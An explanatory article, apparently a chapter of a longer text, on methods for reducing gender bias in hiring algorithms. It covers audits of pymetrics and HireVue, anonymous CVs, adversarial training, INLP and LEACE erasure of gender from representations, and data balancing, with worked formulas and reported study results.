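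In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined pymetrics' source code and described how the company built hiring models. An employer had 50 to 100 of its best staff play 12 computer games, which produced 64 features per person. The software then searched for the features that best distinguished these people from other players while treating demographic groups as equally as possible. The company tested the resulting model on more than 10,000 past players who had given their gender and ethnicity, and would not release a model that failed the four-fifths rule.

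The auditors confirmed that the models did not use gender as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the training data, and failed. But pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and some of its staff co-authored the paper. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They also did not examine whether the games measure ability to do a job, or how the models performed on real applicants.

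Unlike looking for proxies, this method drops the features that affect the selection rates. In the experience example, the women's selection rate is half the men's, so the model fails the rule. The software would look for a version that relies less on experience, even if nobody had decided whether the job needs it. It would keep a proxy that didn't affect the rates. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, raise concerns about incentives and about companies gaming such tests when they use them as a target during development.

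HireVue, at least, has changed its practice since 2019. Rottman and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, compared two methods on video interviews. One removed features that both widened group differences and lowered predictive accuracy. The other kept the features and penalised the model during training for differences between groups. Both reduced the differences while keeping the model accurate, but the penalty worked better. HireVue now promotes the penalty method in *Breaking new ground in bias mitigation* and says it handles 16,000 features. With that many, a model can infer gender from small clues spread across many features, and removing them one at a time is slow. An undated HireVue support page still describes finding and removing the factors that cause bias.

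Workday's 2026 datasheet still lists the removal of features correlated with gender. Harver, another testing firm, now includes the pymetrics games in one of its products. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* reports that men and women have nearly equal chances of advancing, but this does not show which features the software dropped.

### Anonymous CVs and human recruiters

Employers tried hiding applicants' identities from human evaluators long before they tried hiding them from software. The usual success story is the orchestra audition behind a screen, which De-Arteaga and colleagues credit with significantly improving gender diversity. They add that the sound of a candidate's shoes could still reveal their gender, so orchestras put down carpet or asked candidates to take their shoes off.

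Anonymous CVs have a more mixed record. In a French trial, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) randomly gave some volunteering firms anonymous CVs and others ordinary ones. The firms with anonymous CVs were less likely than the others to interview and hire minority applicants. The firms that volunteered may already have treated minority applicants relatively well. Recruiters who knew an applicant's background may also have been more forgiving of weaknesses in the CV, which anonymity prevented. The result may not carry over to gender, because the trial studied ethnic and social background, or to firms that discriminate, which may not have volunteered.

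Managers can also resist anonymous CVs. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) cites research in which managers took them as a sign that their employer didn't trust them. The paper argues against hiding protected attributes such as gender, because a hiring policy has to use these attributes to make its results independent of them.

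## Removing gender from a model's internal representation

Deleting gender clues from applications leaves some behind, and deleting enough to hide gender can also remove information about skill. Engineers can instead leave the text unchanged and edit the numbers a model computes from it.

A language model turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. BERT, an early and much-studied language model, produces 768 numbers for each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a screening model calculates its score from the list. Usually no single number stands for gender, because the information is spread over many of them. A linear classifier can still pick it up by giving each number a weight and adding up the results:

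gender score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

A non-linear classifier, such as a small neural network, can also use more complicated patterns, for example whether a number is unusually far from average in either direction. Some methods of hiding gender work only against linear classifiers. The main methods need the gender of each applicant in the training data, but not of new applicants.

### Training against a gender classifier

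In adversarial training, engineers build a model with three parts. An encoder turns the application into a representation, a score head predicts the label from the representation, and a gender head tries to predict gender from it. Training makes the gender head better at its task while changing the encoder to make that task harder. The joint loss, which is the total error that training tries to reduce, is

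L = L_score + λ · L_gender

The two terms are the errors of the score head and the gender head, and λ sets how much hiding gender counts.

Simply minimising this sum would help the gender head, so the method needs a trick called gradient reversal. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced it to hide which dataset an example came from. A gradient measures how much an error would rise if one of the model's internal weights rose slightly, and training moves each weight in the opposite direction. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the gender head. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the gender head's gradient on the way back. Each encoder weight θ therefore changes as follows, where η is the step size:

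θ ← θ − η (∂L_score/∂θ − λ · ∂L_gender/∂θ)

Suppose that raising one weight would increase the score error at a rate of 0.4 and the gender error at a rate of 1.0. With λ at zero, training lowers the weight, which improves both predictions. With λ at 0.2, the net rate is 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2, so training still lowers the weight, but more slowly. With λ at 0.6, the net rate is 0.4 − 0.6 × 1.0 = −0.2, so training raises the weight, which makes gender harder to predict but the score less accurate. If λ is too low, gender can still be predicted from the representation, and if it is too high, the encoder discards information about the job.

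The encoder learns to hide gender only from the gender head it trained against. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call adversarial methods notoriously hard to train. They cite earlier experiments in which an attribute seemed hidden, but other classifiers of the same design could often recover it. Engineers should therefore test the finished representation with a newly trained gender classifier.

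### Adversarial training on synthetic CVs

Two research teams have tried adversarial training on FairCVdb, a dataset of 24,000 synthetic CVs with equal numbers of men and women. Each CV combines a short biography from the "Bias in Bios" data with details such as education, experience and languages. A formula scores the CVs on these details and the job sector, using weights set by human resources experts. A second set of scores is biased in favour of men.

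Researchers can train a model on the biased scores, as a real employer might unknowingly do, and then compare its shortlist with the unbiased scores. Training on equal numbers of men and women doesn't prevent bias here, because the bias is in the scores.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used 19,200 of the CVs for training and 4,800 for testing, with nine embedding models. A classifier predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies and 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy from the scrubbed ones. They then trained scoring models with and without a gender head and compared each model's top 100 with the top 100 by unbiased score. The ranges below cover the nine embedding models.

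| Biographies | Training | Top-100 places for the less-selected gender | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 19–25 | 90–98% | 35–47% |
| Original | Adversarial | 26–41 | 86–96% | 49–69% |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 40–48 | 78–86% | 61–71% |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 39–47 | 84–92% | 63–75% |

On the original biographies, adversarial training made the shortlist more balanced with all nine embedding models, but deleting names, pronouns and titles (scrubbing) worked better. Adding adversarial training after scrubbing narrowed the gap between the share of the best men found and the share of the best women found for five embedding models and widened it for four. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement scrubbing but not replace it.

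Even that may be generous, because the numbers are small. The true top 100 contains about 50 women, so finding one more or one fewer moves the women's rate by about two percentage points, and the researchers tested each final model only once. They also chose every model's settings partly by how similar men's and women's scores were, so even the ordinary models were already somewhat corrected for bias. Scrubbing does seem like the method to try first, because it takes fewer resources and had the larger effect.

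*Addressing Bias in LLMs* used the same dataset with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, and looked at the top 500. Its adversarial method penalises the information that the representation carries about gender, with λ set at 0.1. The alternative was to find the words that most influenced the biased model, mask the ones that revealed gender, and retrain. These are the results for BERT:

| Training | Women in the top 500 | Share of the true top 500 found |
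|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 30.6% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, words masked | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial | 45.8% | 83.0% |

With RoBERTa, too, masking came closer to equal numbers, and adversarial training found more of the best candidates. Oddly, the adversarial model also did better than the model trained on the correct scores. Hiding gender can't explain that, because the correct scores contained no gender bias. Some of the gain probably comes from other effects of the extra training task, or from chance.

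Both studies used artificial CVs with deliberately added bias. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys expect their conclusions to hold for real CVs, but warn that real CVs are noisier and contain a wider range of proxies.

### Removing gender one direction at a time

Engineers can also edit the representations of a model that they have already trained. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly finds a way to predict gender and removes it. The first step is to train a linear classifier to predict gender, which gives a list of weights w. The second is to subtract from each applicant's representation x the part that the classifier uses:

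x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

Here w·x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the weights are (3, 4) and an applicant's numbers are (2, 1). Then w·x is 10 and w·w is 25, so the new numbers are (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The sum becomes 0 for every applicant, so this classifier now gives the same output for all of them.

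After engineers remove one direction, a new classifier can often still predict gender from the edited numbers. They then remove that classifier's direction too, and repeat the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Each round removes one dimension, and Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's 768-dimensional representations.

Repeated projection may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the other information less.

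### Erasing gender with one formula

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that linear classifiers can't detect gender in a representation if and only if men and women have the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it would give that group's average representation, so when the two averages are the same, men and women get the same average score. Under the usual ways of measuring error in training, the classifier then can't do better than giving everyone the same prediction.

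Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal in a single step. For two genders, the formula simplifies to:

x′ = x − m(x) · d

m(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

In this formula, d is the average man's representation minus the average woman's, μ is the average over everyone, and Σ describes how the numbers in a representation vary together. The value m(x) estimates how far an applicant's representation leans towards the men's. On average, m(x) is exactly 1 higher for men than for women, so subtracting m(x) times d makes the two averages equal. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the representations least.

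Some classifiers can detect gender even when men and women have the same averages. Suppose one of the edited numbers is −1 for half the men, +1 for the other half and 0 for every woman. Both genders average 0, so a logistic regression gives the number no weight. But a rule that labels everyone with a 0 as a woman and everyone else as a man is always right. With equal numbers of men and women, labelling only those above 0.5 as men is right 75% of the time. The guarantee covers linear classifiers trained in the standard way, but not every possible cut-off.

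Non-linear classifiers do recover gender in practice. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on embeddings of words that lean male or female, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still got 85%. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness in LEACE when they applied it to four language models trained on "Bias in Bios" in *TaCo*. A screening model with several layers after the erased representation could therefore still use gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless engineers know in detail how the data were generated.

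Both methods reduced the qualified-candidate gap when researchers used BERT to predict occupations from biographies. The two studies combined the gap over 28 occupations in a way that gives large gaps more weight. Their starting gaps differ slightly.

| Method | Accuracy on occupation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| LEACE, occupation classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

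Names and pronouns were still in the biographies, so these reductions came only from editing the model's internal representations. The last row shows what happened when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the representations with gender erased. The classifier became slightly more accurate, but about two thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared. Retraining a scoring layer is normal, so an employer that does this after erasing gender should measure the gap again.

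A likely reason is that LEACE equalises men and women across the whole dataset. Gender can still be visible within a single occupation, among nurses or surgeons for example, and a refitted classifier can use it there. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, and in each round of INLP they trained the gender classifier only on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

### Why some gender information has to remain

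In "Bias in Bios", most surgeons are men and most nurses are women, so knowing someone's occupation already helps to guess their gender. The best strategy is to guess the more common gender in each occupation, which is right this often:

accuracy = Σ P(occupation) × share of the more common gender in that occupation

Jourdan and colleagues estimate that gender can be guessed from occupation alone with 62% accuracy. A representation that identifies occupation perfectly must therefore let a classifier guess gender at least that accurately, and lower accuracy means the representation has lost information about occupation. Prost and colleagues' classifier reached 68% after they scrubbed the same dataset, so much of its accuracy could have come from occupation.

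The same limit applies to a single job if qualification rates differ. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how well gender can be predicted from the label alone. Applied to hiring, it is

AUROC = 0.5 + |share of men qualified − share of women qualified| / 2

Predicting gender from qualification alone scores 0.625 at employer B, where 50% of the men and 25% of the women are qualified. At employer A, where the shares are equal, it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Requiring a score of 0.5 at every employer would therefore mean removing information about who is qualified from employer B's model.

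A result above the limit means the representation reveals gender in some other way. A result below it doesn't rule this out. He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, their classifier detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, below the limit of 0.886, but it still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. The equivalent check in hiring is to predict gender separately among qualified and unqualified applicants.

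He and colleagues also proved that complete erasure has a side effect when the label and the attribute are related. Suppose a linear score gives 1 to each qualified applicant at employer B and 0 to the others, and the men average 0.5 and the women 0.25. After LEACE, every linear score must have the same average for men and women. This could be done by adding 0.25 to every woman's score, so that a qualified woman scores 1.25 and an equally qualified man scores 1. Someone who thinks employer B should compensate for past discrimination may welcome this, but it doesn't treat equally qualified people neutrally.

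To avoid the side effect, He and colleagues changed LEACE to equalise the averages separately within each label group. In hiring, the average for qualified men would match the average for qualified women, and the same would hold for unqualified men and women. On the X-rays, ordinary LEACE cut a linear model's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731, while the new version cut it only to 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well. But the link between tubes and diagnosis was very strong. In tests on 85 pairs of features in face photos, most of them weakly related, the advantage was small and failed the researchers' planned statistical test.

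Nobody appears to have tried the new version on CVs, and it would be a poor choice for employer A. If the label is "was hired", 40% of the men and 20% of the women have it. Erasing gender within the hired and rejected groups would leave in place the difference that needs correcting. An employer therefore has to know whether its labels are biased before choosing between the two versions.

### Learning separate dimensions for gender and skill

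A more ambitious idea is to train a model to represent gender in some dimensions and skill in others. Researchers call this a disentangled representation. Engineers could then delete the gender dimensions and score applicants on the rest.

Training on applications alone doesn't guarantee that the model will make this separation. Suppose applications vary in two independent ways, gendered writing style g and skill s, which both follow the same bell curve. A model could store g and s, or it could store (g + s)/√2 and (g − s)/√2. The second pair is also independent, follows the same bell curve and contains the same information, so the data fit both versions equally well. In the second version, deleting either number removes half the information about skill and leaves half the information about gender.

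Adding gender records to the training data helps to identify g, but skill and gender may be related in the data. For example, if men in the applicant pool have more years of experience, the model could store experience in the gender dimensions, the skill dimensions or both. To decide where it belongs, engineers have to judge whether experience is a job-relevant factor or a proxy for gender, as they already do when choosing which features to drop.

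Jourdan and colleagues propose a more modest method, TaCo. It breaks a trained model's representation into 20 components, measures how much each one matters for predicting gender and occupation, and deletes those that matter much more for gender. In their RoBERTa model, one component was easy to choose for deletion because it accounted for 32% of the importance for gender and 5% for occupation, and responded to words such as "she" and "his". A less clear case accounted for 16% of the importance for gender and 12% for occupation, and reflected professions dominated by one gender, such as dietitian and software engineer.

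On "Bias in Bios", TaCo hid gender from a small neural network better than INLP or LEACE, with little loss of accuracy in predicting occupation. No classifier can recover the deleted components, as Jourdan and colleagues argue, but the components they keep also carry some gender information. The component that mattered most for occupation accounted for 12% of the importance for gender. They acknowledge that gender and occupation can be entangled in a single component.

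### Whether leakage matters if the score ignores it

A model's representations can reveal gender even if its scores don't depend on it. The adversarial BERT model in *Addressing Bias in LLMs* comes close to this. Its shortlist passed the four-fifths rule, with 0.845 women for every man, but men and women still formed separate groups within each job sector in a plot of its representations. In Islev and colleagues' formula, this leakage adds bias only when the labels favour one gender. An employer with fair labels and good measures of skill could reasonably tolerate some leakage, particularly if removing it makes the scores less accurate.

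Reducing leakage may still be worthwhile because scoring models change. Employers retrain them on new labels, and one representation may serve many jobs. A model that ignores gender information this year may use it next year if a new manager's decisions favour men. The gap returned after Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier, which is a small example of how quickly this can happen.

Low leakage is also weak evidence that a model is fair. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that hiding gender from a classifier is not the same as achieving equal opportunity, although the two tended to go together in their experiments. Erasing gender does not fix errors caused by too few women in the training data or by features that predict women's performance badly.

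Engineers can check whether a model relies on gender by scoring the same applicants with and without LEACE applied to the representation. If the ranking hardly changes, the model probably made little use of linear gender information. A large change is harder to interpret, since LEACE may also have removed information about skills that are related to gender.

Some researchers skip the representation and work on the predictions. Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, add a penalty to the training loss for differences between men's and women's predictions:

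penalty = λ ∫ (Q_men(τ) − Q_women(τ))² dτ

Here Q(τ) is the predicted score at a given point in a group's ranking, so the formula compares the median man with the median woman, the top tenth of men with the top tenth of women, and so on. On "Bias in Bios", this method reduced the bias further than deleting explicit gender words. HireVue's preferred method also penalises group differences during training. A penalty can leave as much gender information in the representation as before, and the employer has to decide whether to apply it to differences among all applicants or only among qualified ones.

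## Balancing the training data

Balancing changes how much each past application counts in training, without altering the applications themselves. Engineers need the gender of past applicants to do this, but the finished model can work without the gender of new ones. There are at least four ways to calculate the weights. The most obvious, giving men and women equal total weight, doesn't change the difference between their hire rates.

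### Four kinds of balancing

Each kind of balancing gives every past applicant a weight, which multiplies that applicant's contribution to the error that training tries to reduce. An applicant with a weight of 2 counts as much as two applicants with a weight of 1. In the formulas, n is the number of past applicants, n(g) is the number of gender g, n(y) is the number with outcome y (hired or rejected), and n(g,y) is the number with both.

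| Kind | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount balancing | n / 2n(g) | Men and women have equal total weight |
| Per-outcome balancing | n(y) / 2n(g,y) | Men and women have equal weight among the hired, and also among the rejected |
| Equal-cell balancing | n / 4n(g,y) | Hired men, rejected men, hired women and rejected women all have equal weight |
| Independence reweighting | n(g) × n(y) / (n × n(g,y)) | Men and women have the same hire rate, and the totals for each gender and outcome stay as they were |

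*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) gives the formulas for headcount, per-outcome and equal-cell balancing. Kamiran and Calders developed independence reweighting to remove discrimination from training data without changing labels.

Employers A and B each hired 320 of 800 men and 40 of 200 women, so the formulas give both employers the same weights.

| | Hired men | Rejected men | Hired women | Rejected women | Men's hire rate | Women's hire rate |
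|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Headcount | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 40% | 20% |
| Per-outcome | 0.56 | 0.67 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 36% | 36% |
| Equal-cell | 0.78 | 0.52 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 50% | 50% |
| Independence | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 36% | 36% |

Before balancing, a man's odds of being hired (320 to 480) are 2.67 times a woman's (40 to 160). Headcount balancing leaves this ratio unchanged because it multiplies the numbers of hired and rejected women by the same factor. It only gives the women's outcomes more weight in training, whatever those outcomes are.

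Independence reweighting weights each group by the size it would have if gender and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual size. Women are 20% of the 1,000 applicants and the employer hired 36% of all applicants, so there would be 0.20 × 0.36 × 1,000 = 72 hired women. There are only 40, so each gets a weight of 72/40 = 1.80. Per-outcome balancing has the same effect as independence reweighting followed by headcount balancing.

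*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) proves that a logistic regression can treat groups equally, both among people with a positive label and among people with a negative one, only if the weighted ratio of positive to negative examples is the same in every group. In hiring data, this means equal weighted hire rates. Balancing headcount doesn't meet that condition unless the ratios were already equal. The proof assumes that the labels are correct, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

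Balancing can also cancel a proxy's effect without deleting the proxy. In the invented file of 1,000 old applications, a logistic regression gave the word "women's" a weight of −0.74. Headcount balancing would only reduce the penalty to −0.59. Independence reweighting would bring it to zero, because the women who used the word would then have the same 18% hire rate as everyone else. This works here only because the recruiters treated those women no worse than other women. If they had particularly disliked women's societies, part of the penalty would remain.

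### The same weights at two employers

Employer A's recruiters passed over qualified women, while employer B's gap came from its applicant pool. Independence reweighting can't tell the two apart.

| Share of qualified applicants hired | A: men | A: women | B: men | B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| After independence reweighting | 77% | 60% | 77% | 90% |

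Employer A hired 40 qualified women, who now count as 72, and rejected 60, who count as 48, so the weighted hiring rate for qualified women is 72/120 = 60%. The qualified women employer B hired also count as 72, but it rejected 10, who count as 8, so its rate is 72/80 = 90%. Per-outcome balancing gives the same percentages.

The weights raise women's odds relative to men's by a factor of 2.67 at both employers, since that was the overall gap. But among qualified applicants, men's odds were 6 times women's at employer A and equal to women's at employer B. The correction is therefore too small for A and unnecessary for B.

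These percentages describe the training data, and a model's selections can differ. A model that can't identify qualified people with certainty tends to miss a larger share of them in a group where they are rarer, even if the labels are fair. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured this in 3,000 simulated datasets with correct labels. In one set-up, a group making up 20% of the data had a positive outcome 7% of the time, against 10% for everyone else. The share of true positives that an ordinary logistic regression missed was 15.8 points higher in that group. Independence reweighting cut the gap to 2.6 points, mostly by finding more people in the small group. Reweighting might therefore help Employer B's qualified women, even though its recruiters had treated them fairly.

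Reweighting did harm when the smaller group had the higher rate of positives, 13.5% against 10%. The model then missed 36.8% of that group's actual positives, up from 30.7%. If an employer had only a few female applicants and they were better qualified on average than the men, reweighting could lead it to reject more of the qualified women. The employer would not see this in overall accuracy, which reweighting changed by less than 0.1 points in every set-up with all six types of model.

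Ionescu and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for a logistic regression that receives group membership as an input. Independence reweighting shifts each person's predicted log-odds by

logit P(hired) − logit P(hired | gender)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). At employers A and B, this multiplies every woman's predicted odds by 2.25 and every man's by 0.84. The overall hire rate is always closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's scores move further. A blind model has to rely on proxies for gender, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that reweighting may affect it differently.

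### Dropping, repeating and weighting

Engineers can produce the same balance by weighting examples, dropping some or repeating some. The table shows the number of applications each method would leave at employer A or B. For weighting, it gives the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², a standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative as the weighted ones.

| | After dropping | After repeating | Effective size after weighting |
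|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 400 | 1,600 | 640 |
| Per-outcome | 400 | 1,600 | 567 |
| Equal-cell | 160 | 1,920 | 439 |
| Independence | 555 | 1,250 | 964 |

Dropping applications is simple and makes training faster, but it throws away information. Equal-cell balancing discards the most, because all four groups must shrink to the size of the smallest, the 40 hired women. Per-outcome balancing by dropping leaves 40 hired and 160 rejected applicants of each gender, which lowers the overall hire rate here from 36% to 20%. Keeping the rate at 36% would leave only 222 applications.

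Repeating CVs keeps all the original data but adds no new information. To balance men and women within each outcome this way, an employer would include each hired woman's CV eight times, and a flexible model could memorise the details of those 40 CVs. Weighting carries the same risk, since a weight of 8 has much the same effect as eight copies.

Independence reweighting needs the smallest changes. The employer can achieve it by adding 32 repeats each of hired women and rejected men and dropping 32 each of rejected women and hired men, which keeps the total at 1,000. *fairmodels* (2021) describes software that can choose these cases either at random or by using a second model to predict each applicant's outcome and picking those close to the cut-off.

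Another option is to create artificial examples. Yu and colleagues compared one such method with weighting on eight datasets about subjects such as income, credit and student grades. On census data for 48,842 people, they measured the share of high earners a model identified in each of four groups defined by sex and race. The largest difference between any two groups was 19 percentage points with no remedy, 17 after independence reweighting, 8 after equal-cell weighting and 7 after adding artificial examples to equalise the cells. Equal-cell weighting and artificial examples both lowered accuracy from 85% to 81%. Creating the artificial examples and training on them took 143 seconds, against 1.3 seconds for the weights, so the extra computing brought little benefit.

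### Gender-swapped copies

Engineers can also add a copy of every application with the gender signals reversed and the label unchanged. "She" becomes "he", Emma becomes James, and the women's chess club becomes the men's chess club. Han and colleagues cite earlier work that used such copies to train software that identifies whom a pronoun refers to, though they did not consider the method directly applicable to their own tasks.

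For employers A and B, this would produce 2,000 applications, with 360 hired and 640 rejected for each gender. The result resembles per-outcome balancing, except that each copy also keeps the original applicant's qualifications. Among qualified applicants, the hire rate for both men and women would be 72% at employer A and 80% at employer B. In this example, copying corrects employer A's gap without overcorrecting at employer B.

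That result assumes that the swap reverses every sign of gender, which is as hard as removing every sign of it. If the engineers swap only names, pronouns and a list of gendered words, a writing style more common among women would still be associated with a 20% hire rate, and a model could learn to penalise it. The copies also add no information about real women's careers, because a "woman" made from a man's CV still has the man's work history.

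### Both remedies on the same biographies

Han and colleagues tested balancing and removing gender information on "Bias in Bios", training a small neural network to predict each person's occupation from BERT's representations. The gap in the table is the qualified-candidate gap, combined over the 28 occupations as in the INLP and LEACE tests. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Remedy | Training examples | Accuracy | Gap in points |
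|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Headcount, by weighting | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Headcount, by dropping | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Per-outcome, by dropping | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Per-outcome, by weighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
| Equal-cell, by weighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Equal-cell, by dropping | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| Adversarial training | 257,000 | 81.1% | 12.7 |
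| INLP | 257,000 | 70.5% | 6.7 |

Balancing the total numbers of men and women achieved almost nothing. Women already wrote or featured in 46% of the biographies, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022), and most of the surgeons were still men after balancing.

The same counts explain why the other kinds of balancing discard so much data. The training set has only 88 female rappers, so equal-cell balancing by dropping keeps 88 people for each of the 56 combinations of gender and occupation, about 5,000 in all. Using weights instead makes each female rapper count about 480 times as much as each male professor. Per-outcome balancing left 37,000 examples, about the number expected if the method also kept each occupation's share of the data the same. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so balancing leaves 366 dietitians, or 14%, and keeping 14% of every occupation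 leaves about 37,000 people. Balancing each occupation separately would have kept about 192,000 people and might have reduced accuracy less.

Per-outcome balancing with 37,000 examples worked better than weighting all 257,000, which is odd because in theory the two methods are meant to achieve the same thing. Han and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it means an employer should test more than one way of balancing before deciding that balancing doesn't work.

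The two remedies are harder to compare because the methods that narrowed the gap more also reduced accuracy more. Adversarial training narrowed the gap by 3.3 points and reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The figures were 6.3 and 2.9 for per-outcome balancing by dropping examples, and 9.3 and 11.8 for INLP. Han and colleagues preferred per-outcome balancing because it came closest to combining the best accuracy and the smallest gap in the experiment.

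A different set-up could easily change that ranking. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) reports an accuracy of 79.5% and a gap of 13.5 points for INLP in a later test on this dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues' original figures lie between those from the two tests. Engineers can evidently use INLP to remove a lot of gender information or only a little, so a single result shows one point on that range. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that both INLP and a version of adversarial training with several gender classifiers perform better with more tuning.

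The comparison better supports combining the two remedies. When Han and colleagues combined per-outcome balancing with INLP or with the several-classifier version of adversarial training, bias fell further. They also gave the model each person's gender, with separate components for men and women. Without balancing, this raised the gap to 19.2 points. With per-outcome balancing, it lowered the gap to 9.2 points at the same 79.4% accuracy as balancing alone. That is a small gain, and an employer would have to tell the model every applicant's gender to get it.

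The test is limited as evidence about hiring because its labels, like those in the other tests on this dataset, contained no prejudiced hiring decisions to correct. It also counted every occupation as a desirable outcome, whereas hiring has only one desirable outcome. In that case, Han and colleagues' formula changes the weights of hired applicants but not those of rejected ones. At employers A and B, this would make the weighted hire rate 27% for men and 53% for women, reversing the gap. An employer adopting their method should replace this formula with ordinary per-outcome balancing.

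### Why balanced images still reveal gender

The best-known evidence against relying on balanced data comes from image recognition. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used two sets of photographs of people. COCO's labels list the objects in each picture, and imSitu's labels name the activity. The researchers used per-outcome balancing by dropping, removing pictures until men and women appeared equally or almost equally often with each label.

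They then measured how much the models' predictions revealed about gender. First, they trained a neural network, which they called an attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the picture's true labels alone. Second, they trained another attacker to guess gender from the image model's outputs. Third, they randomly changed some of the true labels until the labels were as inaccurate as the model, and measured how well they revealed gender. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the second and third results bias amplification, meaning the gender information in a model's predictions beyond what random mistakes would leave.

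| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Gender guessed from model outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Gender guessed from equally inaccurate labels | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Bias amplification, in points | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
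| Mean average precision | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

After balancing, the true labels contained almost no information about gender, but amplification was as large as before. The models also became less precise because they had fewer images to learn from.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a dataset can't be balanced on features that aren't labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and the cooking pictures often include children, who aren't labelled. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. In hiring, a phrase that nobody has counted could have the same effect. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

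Removing gender information worked better than balancing in this experiment. Adversarial training on the last layer of the image model, without balancing, reduced bias amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, while precision fell by only about 2 points. Adding balancing reduced amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but precision dropped to 43.7 and 30.8.

However, the measure favours adversarial training, which trains a model to hide gender from a classifier. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models recognised objects or activities equally well for men and women. The attackers also received numerical scores from the models but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset, and the more detailed scores can reveal more about gender even when a model is no more biased. Balancing did reduce leakage from the models' outputs on COCO, from 70.5% to 63.2%. The study is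 good evidence that balanced labels don't hide gender, but weaker evidence that balancing fails to make decisions fairer.

### Balancing the data for a pre-trained model

Most current text models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a model such as BERT learns general patterns of language from a large collection of text, including whatever that text implies about men's and women's jobs. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. An employer usually controls only the fine-tuning data, so it matters whether balancing that data can undo what the model learned earlier.

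Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, fine-tuned BERT on "Bias in Bios" after deleting pronouns from the biographies. They measured bias as the ratio between the shares of women and men whose occupation the model recognised. Adding random noise to BERT's word representations before fine-tuning made little difference. Across their experiments, the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained the final bias better than the associations between pronouns and jobs that BERT had before fine-tuning.

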